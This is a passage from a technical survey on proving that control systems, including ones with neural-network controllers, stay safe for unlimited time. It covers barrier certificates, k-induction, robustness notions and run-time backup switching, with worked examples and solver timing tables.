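
Trajectories then stay where B ≤ −ε. B is still positive on the unsafe states, so the strip where B is between −ε and 0 separates them from the trajectories. The same work defines a Type 2 version that lets trajectories leave the set for a limited time.

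Two theorems connect these conditions to the solver. The first is that an ε-barrier function proves safety for all time, so a confirmation from the solver is a proof of safety, whatever δ was. The second, a robustness theorem, is that for any ε there is a positive δ so small that tightening every inequality by δ does not change whether the conditions hold. A solver with a tolerance of δ or less must therefore confirm every true ε-barrier function. A user can again keep lowering δ until the solver confirms the function.

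The robustness theorem, as stated, has an exception. With ε = 0.75, the one-neuron example with its original initial set meets both conditions, and the rate at |x| = 0.5 is about −0.42. But B is exactly −0.75 at x = 0.5, so the first condition has no slack and no positive δ is small enough. Choosing ε = 0.7 removes the problem.

With ε = 0.1, the certificate's conditions hold by a wide margin. B equals −0.1 at |x| ≈ 0.949, where its rate of change is about −1.0, and no initial state has B above −0.75. If γ is 0.9 and δ is 0.001, even the weakened violation conditions have no solution, so the solver must confirm the certificate.

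The 2019 experiments tested the conditions on four nonlinear systems. One was the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system in which trajectories inside a closed curve settle at the origin and those outside it escape. dReal confirmed the candidate barrier V − 90, where V is a polynomial of degree 6, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 10⁻⁴. The tolerance δ was ten times ε, which does not weaken the proof. V − 110 is not a barrier, since the level V = 110 lies outside the closed curve.

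The powertrain experiment used a model of fuel control in a car engine, with a conventional controller rather than a trained network. The model's four variables are the pressure in the intake manifold, the air-fuel ratio relative to its ideal value, the controller's estimate of the pressure, and the controller's internal state. The barrier function is B = zᵀPz − 0.01, where P is a matrix of constants and z lists 14 products of the variables, each of degree at most 2, so B has degree at most 4. dReal confirmed that B decreases over time wherever B = −ε.

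The other two systems were a pendulum, with ε = 0.01, and a simplified jet engine, with ε = 0.1. For each, dReal confirmed a range of barriers of different sizes. According to *Artifact evaluation* (Kong, 2018), rebuilding and rerunning all the experiments takes about six minutes in a virtual machine on a laptop, not including the time to find the candidates.

### Barriers across jumps

In a hybrid automaton, each mode can have its own function B. The three conditions apply in every mode, the third only at states that satisfy the mode invariant. Jumps need a fourth condition:

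4. If B ≤ 0 just before a jump, then B ≤ 0 just after it, using the new mode's function and the reset variables.

Then no single flow or jump can make B positive, so by induction no sequence of flows and jumps can. Each kind of jump needs only one check, however many times it happens.

A digital version of the one-neuron controller shows why jumps can't be ignored. Suppose the network runs once every Δ time units and holds its command in between. The continuous loop's certificate, B = x² − 1, no longer works, because at x = 1 with a held command of 0 the machine moves outwards. If Δ is 2, the machine is actually unsafe. From x = 0.5 the network outputs about −0.92, and holding that command takes the machine past x = −1.5 after about 1.74 time units.

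With Δ = 0.1, a different function works. Let c be the time since the network last ran. The held command u is constant until the next run, when the machine will be at

p = (x + u)e^(Δ − c) − u

Let B = p² − 1. The conditions in the version that allows a rate of zero are:

- At the start the network has just run, and |p| is at most 0.46, so B is negative.
- The command always lies between −2 and 2. If |x| ≥ 1.5, then |p| is at least 1.44, so B is positive on every unsafe state.
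- During a flow, the predicted position p does not change, so the rate of B is exactly zero.
- At a jump the machine has reached its predicted position, so x = p. The new prediction is about 1.105p − 0.210 tanh(p), which is at most 0.945 in size whenever |p| ≤ 1.

This proves that the sampled controller is safe for any number of runs. The formula for p exists because the equation between samples is linear, and few plants have an equation that simple.

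*Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (Platzer and Qian, 2026) handles jumps by treating each control period as one pass through a loop. Its example is a cart that must keep its position x between −2 and 2. At most half a time unit passes between decisions. The controller sets the velocity v to −1 if x ≥ 1 and to 1 if x ≤ −1. Otherwise it may choose any v between −1 and 1.

The loop invariant requires both x and v to lie between −2 and 2. It holds initially, where x = v = 0, and it implies the safety requirement. If it holds at the start of a period, it also holds at the end. A cart that starts a period between −1 and 1 moves at most 0.5, and a cart further out moves inwards.

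Proof methods that require a gap between the starting states and the unsafe ones fail on this cart, because a period may begin at x = 2, on the edge of the safe set. Platzer and Qian use a notion of robustness that lets a period begin on the edge but requires the system to be strictly inside the safe set at every later moment. They proved that every claim that is robust in this sense has a formal proof, provided the equations are polynomial and the sets and time are bounded. With a suitable loop invariant, proving such a claim about a single period establishes safety for any number of periods.

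### When must a certificate exist?

Some safe systems have no barrier certificate. One is x' = x², the intended law from the slow-escape example. A certificate B would have to be zero or less at the start, x = −1, and positive at the unsafe state, x = 1. At the last zero of B before x = 1, its slope cannot be negative. The speed x² cannot be negative either, so B does not fall there and condition 3 fails.

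Prajna and Rantzer's version also fails for this law, but the version with λB succeeds if λ = 1 and B is 0 for x ≤ 0 and e^(−1/x) for x > 0. This function is smooth, and its rate of change along the flow equals B everywhere. No polynomial works for any λ, so a search limited to polynomials would find no certificate even though the system is safe.

Converse theorems identify systems that are guaranteed to have a certificate. Prajna and Rantzer proved that their version of the conditions has a solution exactly when the system is safe in X, under these assumptions:

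- The initial set, the unsafe set and X are closed and bounded.
- The function f is continuously differentiable.
- Some function falls strictly along the flow at every state in X.

A four-state example illustrates the idea. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads to states 3 and 4. State 1 is initial and state 4 is unsafe. A certificate assigns each state a number so that the numbers never rise along a transition, but state 4 has a higher number than state 1. If no such numbers exist, then by linear programming duality one unit of flow can be sent along the transitions from state 1 to state 4, and that flow traces an unsafe path. The proof for differential equations replaces this flow with a density spread over the state space.

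The third assumption is restrictive. At an equilibrium f is zero, so no function can decrease along trajectories there, and X cannot contain the equilibrium where the controller is meant to settle. Prajna and Rantzer suggest removing a neighbourhood of the equilibrium from X. This works if the neighbourhood contains no initial or unsafe states and trajectories either never leave it or never enter it. In the one-neuron example the equilibrium at 0 is itself an initial state, so this remedy doesn't apply, even though x² − 1 is a valid certificate.

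Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, replaced that assumption with robustness. A certificate must exist if

- the system stays safe when its velocity may differ from f by up to some ε > 0 at every moment,
- the closures of the initial and unsafe sets do not overlap, and
- the set of safe states is bounded.

The one-neuron machine qualifies because it stays safe under any disturbance of less than about 0.53 to its speed, but the law x' = x² is not robust, so it does not qualify.

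Ratschan also proved that the states reachable within some finite time, under slightly disturbed dynamics, form an inductive invariant for such a system. Otherwise the system could reach infinitely many points at least a fixed distance apart, and these would not fit in a bounded region. The theorem doesn't give the length of that time.

Liu found a gap in the first proof, which relies on the unstated assumption that the closure of the disturbed reachable set contains no unsafe state. The counterexample is x' = −x with starts up to 0.1 from zero and disturbances up to 0.2. The state can come arbitrarily close to |x| = 0.2 but never reaches it. If the unsafe set begins at exactly 0.2 (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip), the closure contains an unsafe state. In this example, limiting disturbances to 0.1 avoids the problem. With the missing assumption added, Liu proved the stronger result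 that if the system stays safe under disturbances up to δ, then for every smaller δ' it has a barrier certificate that also works under disturbances up to δ'.

Without these assumptions, a safe system may have no continuous barrier function that depends only on the state. *Characterization of Safety and Conditional Invariance for Nonlinear Systems* (Maghenem and Sanfelice, 2019) gives an example. If B may also depend on time, a barrier function exists exactly when the system is safe, given mild conditions on the dynamics. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) cautions that such functions may be hard to construct and use in practice.

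A failed search for a certificate does not show that a controller is unsafe, which only an unsafe trajectory can prove. A safe system may have no certificate of the chosen kind, or it may have one outside the family of functions searched. Even when a converse theorem guarantees that a certificate exists, it doesn't limit how complicated B may have to be.

### Finding a certificate

Most methods fix a template for B, such as a polynomial of a given degree, and search for its coefficients. The candidates for B in the 2019 dReal experiments came from simulations, and so did the ones Tuncali and colleagues used for their steering network.

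dReal can also search for the coefficients itself, using the method of Kong and colleagues. The formula then reads "there are coefficients such that, for all states, the conditions hold". The solver repeatedly looks for states that violate the conditions and uses them to rule out coefficients. This reverses the usual roles of the answers. The user now hopes for delta-sat, which guarantees only that the coefficients satisfy the conditions loosened by δ. The result is a candidate, and it needs a second check in which the search for violations comes back unsat.

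When f is polynomial and polynomial inequalities describe the sets, sum-of-squares programming is a faster method. It ensures that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, and an efficient numerical optimiser finds the coefficients. But Panja and Platzer warn that small rounding errors in the optimiser can produce an invalid certificate. The usual safeguard is to check the certificate afterwards with exact algebra, but this check may run out of time.

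Panja and Platzer's method, presented in December 2025, searches for the certificate and an algebraic proof of its validity in a single optimisation. The proof relies on the fact that 1 plus a sum of squares can never be zero. If the equations describing a violation can be combined into such an expression, they have no common solution, so there is no violation. The method then converts the numbers in the proof to exact fractions and checks that the sum of squares is still valid. They show valid certificates for four examples.

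However, the label "correct by construction" may be too strong. In the equations on Panja and Platzer's slides, only the condition on initial states is written as a violation. The other two equations state that the conditions on unsafe states and on the flow hold. Refuting this system therefore proves only the first condition. The other two still depend on the numerical optimiser, so a cautious user would check them exactly. The method also requires polynomials, which excludes even the single tanh neuron unless it is replaced by a polynomial approximation with a proven error bound.

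## Can a bounded check serve as the step of an induction?

A bounded check can prove unbounded safety if it shows that every trajectory from some set S returns to S within the time bound without reaching an unsafe state. By induction, the trajectory then stays safe through every later return. Someone has to propose S, as with a barrier certificate, but S can be cruder because the solver follows the trajectories instead of testing their direction at the boundary.

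### The returning set

Let S be a set that contains every initial state. Suppose that for some time T > 0, every trajectory that starts in S

- avoids the unsafe set from time 0 to time T, and
- is in S at time T.

If the model is time-invariant, meaning that a state's future does not depend on when the machine reaches it, the machine is safe forever. The proof is by induction. A trajectory from an initial state is in S at time 0. If it is in S at time nT, the rest of it is a trajectory starting in S, so it avoids the unsafe set until time (n + 1)T, when it is in S again. Every moment falls into one of these intervals, so the trajectory is never unsafe.

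This takes little checking for the sampled one-neuron machine. Its plant is x' = x + u, the neuron sets u = −2 tanh(x) every 0.1 time units, and states with |x| ≥ 1.5 are unsafe. Let S be the states with |x| ≤ 1 just after the neuron has run. From x = 1, the machine ends the period at about 0.945, and every other start in S ends at least as close to zero, so a period that begins in S also ends in S. Because x moves in only one direction while the machine holds a command, |x| also stays at or below 1 during the period.

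dReach can check this with two queries at depth 0. Both start from |x| ≤ 1 with u = −2 tanh(x) and the clock at zero. The goal is |x| ≥ 1.5 in the first query and |x| > 1 with the clock at 0.1 in the second. With δ = 0.001, the margin of 0.055 at the end of the period is large enough that the solver must return unsat for both. A check that unrolled the loop from the initial states would need 599 jumps to cover 60 time units. The barrier certificate for this machine relied on an exact formula for the plant's motion. dReal can enclose the motion numerically, so the same two queries also work for plants without such a formula.

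The check has to start from all of S, because a check from the initial state alone can pass for a machine that later fails. The slow-escape machine, x' = x² + 0.0001, starts at x = −1 and is at about 0.076 after 300 seconds. If S is the interval from −1 to 0.5 and T is 300 seconds, this trajectory avoids the unsafe states up to time T and is in S at time T, but the machine fails about 12 seconds later. A check from all of S would have exposed the problem, because a machine at x = 0.5 reaches x = 1 in about one second.

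Declared variable ranges are more dangerous here than in an ordinary bounded check. If a trajectory from S leaves a declared range, the search drops it, and the solver reports that everything returned to S. The user then has a false proof for all time instead of a misleading answer about a few seconds. The induction also requires time-invariant dynamics. A draining battery changes the plant from lap to lap, so the charge has to be a state variable, and S has to include every level it can fall to.

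The rule Kresse and colleagues use to certify a controller for an infinite horizon is a special case. It applies when the set computed at one step lies inside the set computed at the previous step. Here S is the previous set and T is one control step.

### k-induction

For systems that move in steps, there is a version that uses the safety requirement itself as the set. Anand, Murali and colleagues (2022), in *k-Inductive Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, write it for a property P that should hold at every step:

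- Base case: P holds at steps 0 to k − 1.
- Step: whenever P holds at k steps in a row, it also holds at the next one.

Ordinary induction is the case k = 1. A larger k makes the base case longer and the step easier to prove, since there are more assumptions to use.

Consider a controller that acts on a measurement from the previous period. Let e be the current tracking error and m the stored measurement, with the rule

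e → 0.5e − 0.4m, m → e

The machine starts with |e| ≤ 0.5 and m = e, and the requirement is |e| ≤ 1. With k = 1, the step fails. For example, if e = 1 and m = −10, the next error is 4.5. The machine never stores −10 in its memory, but the step starts from any state that satisfies the requirement, and the requirement doesn't restrict m.

The step succeeds with k = 2. After one period, m equals the earlier error, which the step assumes is at most 1 in size, so the next error is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Adding |m| ≤ 1 to the property would give the same proof with k = 1, but the user would have to think of that condition.

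Both parts of a k-induction proof are bounded formulas. The base case is the usual bounded check up to depth k − 1. The step formula describes a chain of k + 1 states, joined by the dynamics, in which the first k are safe and the last is not. The chain need not start at an initial state. If the plant moves between samples, the formula must allow the unsafe state to occur at any time in the final period. An unsat answer from a delta-complete solver applies to each formula exactly as written, so chaining the answers adds no numerical error, however many steps the system later takes.

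A delta-sat answer for the induction step is harder to interpret. The solver may have found a solution to only the weakened formula, or it may have found a real chain of states that ends by violating the property but starts in a state the machine never reaches. Neither shows that the machine is unsafe. The user can lower δ, raise k or strengthen the property.

Raising k does not always help. Suppose the unsafe states of the one-neuron machine are those with |x| ≥ 3. When the machine starts from |x| ≤ 0.5, it settles towards zero and stays far from the unsafe states. At x = 1.915 the neuron's command cancels the drift, and just above that point the machine moves slowly outwards. The closer it starts to that point, the longer it takes to reach 3, so for every k some chain of k safe steps is followed by an unsafe one. The property |x| < 3 is therefore not k-inductive for any k, although |x|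 ≤ 1 is inductive with k = 1. In a finite model, the user could rule out chains that repeat a state, and the step would then succeed for a large enough k. That does not help here, because these chains never repeat a state.

Cimatti and co-authors note that bounded model checking and k-induction both extend naturally to linear hybrid automata, with a solver for linear arithmetic. The induction step for a nonlinear plant needs a solver such as dReal.

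### Continuous time

Stanley Bak introduced a continuous counterpart of k-induction in *t-Barrier Certificates* (2018) and proved it sound for continuous and hybrid systems. The method combines symbolic reasoning with time-bounded reachability along the barrier. It accepts more functions as barriers than the ordinary barrier conditions do, and it still proves safety for unlimited time. Bak demonstrated it on a nonlinear oscillator, using the solver Z3 for the symbolic reasoning and Flow* for reachability.

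A direct translation of the k-induction step into continuous time is that no trajectory can spend t time units inside a set and then leave it. Anand and colleagues describe Bak's method as relying on backward reachability, and a small example shows why that direction is useful. Take the spiral

x' = −0.5x − y, y' = x − 0.5y

Its trajectories turn by one radian per time unit while their distance from the origin shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/2). The square |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1 is not an inductive invariant, because y' = x − 0.5 on its top edge, so trajectories leave the square there wherever x > 0.5.

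Every such exit point is at least √1.25 (about 1.118) from the origin. Half a time unit earlier, the trajectory was at least 1.118 × e^0.25 (about 1.436) from the origin. It was therefore outside the square, whose farthest points, the corners, are about 1.414 from the origin. By symmetry, the same holds for the other edges, so no trajectory can spend half a time unit inside the square and then leave. If all trajectories from the initial states stay inside for the first half unit, they stay inside forever.

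The 2019 work on ε-barrier functions allows trajectories to leave for a while. For a chosen ε > 0 and time T, a continuous function B is a Type 2 ε-barrier function if

- B ≤ −ε for every initial state,
- every trajectory that starts where B ≤ −ε has B ≤ −ε' at time T, for some ε' > ε, and
- these trajectories keep B ≤ −ε* during the whole of [0, T], for some positive ε* ≤ ε.

These conditions fit the returning-set rule, with S as the set of states where B ≤ −ε. Trajectories may leave S during the lap, but they can't reach B = 0, and they return to S with a margin.

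For the spiral, let the unsafe states be those where |x| or |y| is at least 1.2, and let B = max(|x|, |y|) − 1.2. With ε = 0.2, S is the square. A trajectory from a corner moves outward until one coordinate is about 1.077 in size, so B stays below −0.12. After one time unit, every trajectory from the square is within 0.858 of the origin, where B is below −0.34. If the initial states lie in the square, all three conditions hold with T = 1.

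A delta-complete solver can handle the Type 2 conditions too. For any ε there is a δ small enough that the tolerance doesn't change the result. But the solver has to integrate the dynamics from a large set. An enclosure that stays tight when it starts from a box a few centimetres wide may grow too large to be useful when it starts from an S that covers the machine's whole working range.

In the example that dReal checked, the initial states have both coordinates between −0.1 and 0.1, and the unsafe states have both between −2 and −1.1. With ε = 0.1, some trajectories that start in the set B ≤ 0 are outside it at times 0.14 and 0.28, but by time 0.4 all of them are inside the smaller set B ≤ −0.1. B stays at or below 1 on all of them up to time 10.

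This example does not fit the printed definition, because the third condition requires B to stay below zero throughout. It is still a valid proof by the returning-set rule, as long as B exceeds 1 on every unsafe state. A lap of 0.4 time units instead of 10 would have given the same guarantee.

### Barriers that may rise for a few steps

An ordinary barrier function in discrete time may never rise from one step to the next. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, allow it to rise for a while. They require that

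- B ≤ 0 on the initial states and B > (k − 1)ε on the unsafe ones,
- a single step raises B by at most ε wherever B ≤ (k − 1)ε, and
- k steps together do not raise B at all wherever B ≤ 0.

If the machine starts with B ≤ 0, it has B ≤ 0 again after k steps. In between, B can rise by ε at most k − 1 times, which is too few for the machine to reach an unsafe state. The set B ≤ 0 is therefore another returning set, with a lap of k steps.

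Wooding and colleagues' main example has two variables and a time step of 0.1 seconds. Its neural network is the certificate, and the system has no learned controller. The network has four hidden neurons, two with sine activations and two with cosine activations. With k = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, dReal found a violation in the first candidate. They added 20 points near the violation to the training data and retrained the network, and dReal then found no violation.

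The same function fails the ordinary test with k = 1. dReal's counterexample is near (0.639, −2), where the printed coefficients put B at about −0.2. One step can raise B by at most 0.1, so the machine stays inside the set B ≤ 0. The ordinary test failed because it does not allow B to rise at all. A one-step test that required only that the machine stay in the set might have succeeded, so the paper's conclusion that only the k-inductive conditions could give a valid result is too strong.

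A more serious gap is the theory's assumption that the system never leaves its state set, which in the example is the square from −2 to 2 in both variables. Under the example's own equations, a trajectory starting at (1.5, −1) leaves that square on the eleventh step, after about one second. dReal checked nothing outside the square. In this case both variables keep growing, so the trajectory does not come back and enter the unsafe region, but the certificate doesn't prove that.

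Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, state for discrete-time systems that a K-inductive barrier certificate exists exactly when the system is safe. In their version, which follows k-induction more closely, if B is below a threshold at K states in a row, it must also be below it at the next state. The theorem holds for every K, including 1, so a larger K does not make more systems certifiable in principle. For K = 1, the certificate can be a function that is 0 at every reachable state and 1 at all others, but writing it down requires already knowing which states the system can reach.

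A larger k therefore allows simpler functions to qualify. In *A Scenario Approach for Synthesizing k-Inductive Barrier Certificates*, Murali, Trivedi and Zamani write that the polynomials can have a lower degree but must meet harder, non-convex conditions. They compute the certificates from random samples. According to Wooding and colleagues, this approach gives guarantees that hold with a certain probability, which improves with more data. The probability concerns the certificate, which may be wrong even for a deterministic system because the samples missed something.

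### When the machine itself is random

When disturbances are random, a certificate B can give a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. In the setting of Anand and colleagues, B is never negative, is at most ε on the initial states and is at least 1 on the unsafe ones. If the expected value of B never rises from one step to the next, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε.

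That condition is hard to meet. A common relaxation lets the expected value rise by up to c at each step, but it guarantees only a probability of 1 − ε − cT over T steps, which falls to zero after enough steps. Anand and colleagues keep the relaxation and add that the expected value must not rise over k steps. The probability of staying safe forever is then at least

1 − kε − k(k − 1)c/2

The formula can be understood by splitting the steps into k interleaved sequences, each containing every k-th step. The expected value never rises within a sequence. The sequences start at expected values of at most ε, ε + c, ..., ε + (k − 1)c, and each of these numbers is an upper bound on the probability that its sequence ever reaches an unsafe state. The formula subtracts the sum of these bounds from 1.

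Their example has seven states and a true probability of 0.99 of staying safe. No linear function meets the ordinary conditions, but B = 0.1x + 0.01 meets the new conditions with k = 3, ε = 0.05 and c = 0.02. This proves that the system stays safe for all time with probability at least 0.79. With the same ε and c, the relaxation alone would give no guarantee beyond 47 steps. B is only 0.03 at the initial state, so ε could be lowered to 0.03, which would raise the bound to 0.85.

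*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) applies k-inductive conditions of this kind to systems with neural controllers and adds upper bounds on the safety probability. When the guaranteed lower bound is low, a user can check the upper bound to see whether the controller is dangerous or the certificate is poor. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses several functions together to prove safety instead of relying on one.

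These results give a weaker kind of guarantee than a deterministic proof. A bound of 0.79 allows a failure in one run out of five. A deterministic k-inductive proof rules out every failure in the model, but it covers random disturbances only if the model sets a fixed limit on them and the proof considers every disturbance within that limit.

### The cart, unrolled and by induction

Platzer and Qian's cart allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of check. The cart must keep its position x between −2 and 2, and at most half a time unit passes between decisions. It moves inwards at speed 1 whenever |x| ≥ 1, and elsewhere it may choose any velocity v from −1 to 1.

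Unrolling ten steps from the start covers at most 5 seconds, if the time unit is a second. It may cover much less, because decisions can follow each other quickly.

The inductive proof checks a single step, starting from every state that satisfies the loop invariant, which requires x and v to both lie between −2 and 2. No step from this set leaves it, so the cart is safe after any number of steps.

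A person can prove this step easily, but dReach may fail to. A period may last no time at all, so a cart that starts one at x = 2 may also end it there. The exact formula "a period starts with x at most 2 and ends with x above 2" has no solution, but the weakened one lets x end anywhere above 2 − δ, which includes x = 2, so no value of δ guarantees that the solver will return unsat. A smaller interval doesn't help, because the same problem occurs at its edge.

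The difficulty disappears if the period is fixed at exactly half a time unit. If S is |x| ≤ 1.9, the cart never gets beyond 1.9 during a period and is within 1.5 at the end, so both questions have wide margins. Control engineers often have a fixed period anyway, and even a guaranteed minimum length would give the solver some margin.

### Why some robust proofs cannot be chained

The cart's trouble at the edge is an instance of a general one. Proof methods that rely on numerical approximation need robustness, and there are several ways to define it. Platzer and Qian compare three for a safety claim about a limited time, in which trajectories start in a set I and must stay in a set S:

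| Notion | Requirement | Can proofs be chained? | Complete proof system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State robustness | Trajectories are strictly inside S at every moment, including the start | No | Yes |
| Dynamics robustness | Trajectories stay in S even if the velocity is off by less than some ε > 0 | Yes | No |
| Topological robustness | Trajectories start in S and are strictly inside it at every later moment | Yes | Yes |

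The first and third requirements also apply to starting states on the edge of I, but for topological robustness, only the states in I itself have to be in S at the start.

An inductive step must show that a system starting in a set stays in essentially the same set. State robustness would require the whole set, including its boundary, to lie strictly inside itself, which is impossible for a bounded, non-empty set. A method that proves only state-robust claims can therefore prove many separate facts about the first five seconds, but not the inductive step needed to combine them into a proof for all time.

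The returning-set rule avoids this problem by using different sets at different times. Before time T, trajectories only have to avoid the unsafe set, which can be some distance outside S. They don't have to be back in S until time T, when they may be well inside it. Both conditions can therefore hold with a margin for numerical error.

Topological robustness is the weakest of the three. Any claim that is robust in one of the other senses is also topologically robust, but the converse fails. Take x' = v and v' = 1, starting with x = v = 0, and require x ≥ 0 for one time unit. The exact motion is x = t²/2, which is positive for all t > 0, so the claim is topologically robust. But if the speed is too low by a constant ε > 0, then x = t²/2 − εt, which is negative for 0 < t < 2ε. The claim still holds only under errors that start at zero and grow with time, such as a speed error of t/4.

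"Robust" here therefore does not imply robustness to real disturbances, which can occur partway through a control period. The cart's step does better than the definition requires, because its invariant still holds if the speed is off by any amount less than 1.

Platzer and Qian's main theorem is that whenever a claim is topologically robust, the formula stating its robustness has a formal proof in differential dynamic logic, a proof system for hybrid systems. An algorithm can find this proof. Some safety claims that are not robust also have formal proofs in this logic. A second algorithm takes a chosen disturbance and either produces a proof of robust safety or correctly reports that the system is not robustly safe under a disturbance of that size.

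The proof of the theorem splits the period in two. Just after the start, a trajectory may be arbitrarily close to the edge of S, where no numerical approximation is accurate enough, so the proof uses exact algebra to show that the trajectory moves inwards. After that, the trajectory is some distance inside S, and numerical approximation is sufficient. The hard part was to show that the proof can switch from algebra to approximation at the same moment for every starting state.

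The theorem requires polynomial equations, bounded times, and bounded sets described by polynomial inequalities. To extend the result from one control period to unlimited time, someone must also supply a loop invariant whose induction step is robust.

A sampled ReLU controller can meet the polynomial conditions if the plant does. The machine holds the command constant during each period, so the network appears only in the description of the starting states, which polynomial conditions can express because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. A tanh network does not fit, because no polynomial conditions describe it exactly. The theorem guarantees that the search for a proof will end, but not that it will end soon for a network with thousands of neurons.

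### Induction while the machine runs

If nobody can find an invariant for the learned controller, the induction can still proceed one step at a time during operation. It then uses the invariant of a simpler backup controller that engineers have proved safe. Before each action of the learned controller, a bounded check tests whether the backup could still keep the machine safe afterwards. If so, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

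The induction hypothesis is that the backup can keep the machine safe from its current state. This has to hold at the start. If the check approves an action, the hypothesis holds after that action. If the check doesn't approve it, the backup acts instead, and the hypothesis still holds because it held before.

Islam, Murthy and colleagues build such a switch in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. A barrier certificate for the backup controller defines a recoverable region, from which the backup keeps the plant safe forever. At each time step, the switching logic samples the state and computes whether the plant could leave that region within one decision period under the unverified controller. If it could, the backup takes control. They applied the method to a water-tank pump and to a car that must obey a stop sign.

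A simple car illustrates how much freedom the learned controller keeps. Suppose the car approaches a stop line at 20 m/s and its controller chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. The car brakes at 5 m/s² and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The backup controller brakes fully until the car stops, then keeps it stationary. From speed v, the car can stop within v²/10 metres, so at 20 m/s it needs 40 metres.

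| Action for the next 0.1 s | Distance covered (m) | Braking distance afterwards (m) | Distance needed now (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 2.00 | 40.00 | 42.00 |
| Accelerate fully | 2.01 | 40.80 | 42.81 |

At 42.5 metres from the line, the check would let the network hold the car's speed but not accelerate. At 41.9 metres it would reject both actions, and the backup would stop the car just before the line. Each check covers only the next 0.1 seconds, but together the checks keep the car behind the line however long it drives.

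The check does not have to analyse the network if the command is already known and stays constant until the next decision. A network with a billion parameters is then no harder to supervise than one with ten. What the argument does need is this:

- The machine starts in the recoverable region.
- The proof about the backup is correct, and the plant model covers the real machine, including worn brakes or a wet road.
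- The sensors report the state accurately, or the check allows for their largest error.
- The check finishes before the next decision, and the switch to the backup works.

The last point rules out a full dReach run in most cases. dReach took 8.1 seconds to check the bouncing ball to a depth of ten jumps, and only a tenth of a second is available here, though a run-time check has far fewer jumps to cover. A designer can treat a timeout, or any answer other than "safe", as a reason to switch, so that slow checks reduce performance but not safety.

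The proof covers the network, check and backup together. Even if every action the network proposed would cause a collision, the car would stay safe, though it would be braking constantly.

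## Which learned controllers have been proved safe without a time limit?

A run-time switch keeps a machine safe whatever its network outputs. Proving that a network is safe without such a switch is harder, and researchers have done it for only a few learned controllers, most of them for machines with two or three state variables.

### A steering network with up to 1,000 neurons

The car study by Tuncali and colleagues is an early example. They wanted to prove that the car never gets more than five units from its line or turns nearly at right angles to it. The neurons in the network's single hidden layer use tansig, MATLAB's version of tanh. They built a barrier certificate as follows:

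1. Simulate the closed loop from random starting states.
2. Use a linear program, a fast and standard kind of optimisation, to find a quadratic function W of d and θ that is positive and falls along the simulated trajectories.
3. Ask dReal for a state, outside both the initial and the unsafe regions, where W fails to fall faster than 10⁻⁶ per time unit. If dReal returns one, simulate from that state, add the results to the linear program and repeat.
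4. Once dReal returns unsat, choose a level ℓ so that the ellipse W ≤ ℓ contains the initial region and misses the unsafe one. Two more dReal queries check these two properties.

If all three queries are unsat, B = W − ℓ is a barrier certificate and the car is safe for all time.

Step 2 needs only a linear program, even though the network is nonlinear, because at any known state both W and its rate of change are linear in the unknown coefficients. For example, if W is ad² + bdθ + cθ², then at d = 2 and θ = 0.1 it equals 4a + 0.2b + 0.01c. The query in step 3 leaves out the initial region because that region contains the target, where the car settles and W can't keep falling.

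Only the query in step 3 contains the network. The table gives averages over 30 runs, each with different random simulations:

| Hidden neurons | Rounds of steps 2 and 3 | Time per network query (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 55 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 32 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 40 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 49 |
| 70 | 2.8 | 15.6 | 122 |
| 80 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 43 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 43 |
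| 100 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 35 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 379.8 | 746 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 379.4 | 643 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50.4 | 153 |

Network size alone is a poor guide to how long a proof will take. The largest network took about two and a half minutes, but the networks with 300 and 500 neurons took more than ten minutes. Tuncali and colleagues attribute this to the heuristics dReal uses to split and prune boxes.

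The proof is for a straight path, although the network was trained on a path made of straight segments. At a corner, the heading error jumps by the angle of the turn. If the new state is still inside the ellipse, the proof applies again, but otherwise it gives no guarantee. A right-angled corner would put the car in the unsafe set immediately. Proving safety on a route with corners would require adding the jumps to the model and checking them too.

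Tuncali and colleagues also assume that the deployed network is the same as the one in the dReal query, including its weights and activation functions. They ran the simulations in MATLAB, which may compute exponentials slightly differently from dReal. This difference can't invalidate the proof, because they used the simulations only to find candidates for W. But the car's computer also has to evaluate the network, and the query guarantees only a tiny margin for its rounding errors. In the model, the network also acts continuously, so a version that samples the state at intervals would need its own proof.

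### Training the controller and its certificate together

A trained controller may not have a certificate of the kind being sought. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, avoided this problem by training the controller and a barrier function B at the same time, each as a neural network. The controller has a single hidden layer of five ReLU neurons. B has ten neurons that use a smooth approximation of ReLU, since the barrier conditions involve B's gradient.

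Training needs no simulations. For the car, Zhao and colleagues laid a grid of 256 by 256 points over the state space and added a penalty for each point that violated a barrier condition. The condition that B must fall applies only where B = 0, and a grid point almost never lies exactly there, so they imposed it wherever B was within 0.01 of zero. They stopped training when the total penalty reached zero.

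A penalty of zero proves nothing about the states between grid points, so Zhao and colleagues passed each pair of networks to iSAT3, the interval solver that Scheibler's group had used on the cart and pole. The first car controller had zero penalty but failed this check. They retrained it with the stricter requirement that B fall at a rate of at least 0.01 near its zero level, and iSAT3 then verified it.

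They repeated this for four other plants, with networks of the same size:

| Plant | State variables | Average training time (s) | Verification time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a line | 2 | 26 | 8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 219 | 15 |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 219 | 5 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 766 | 1,345 |
| Academic test system | 3 | 891 | 6,071 |

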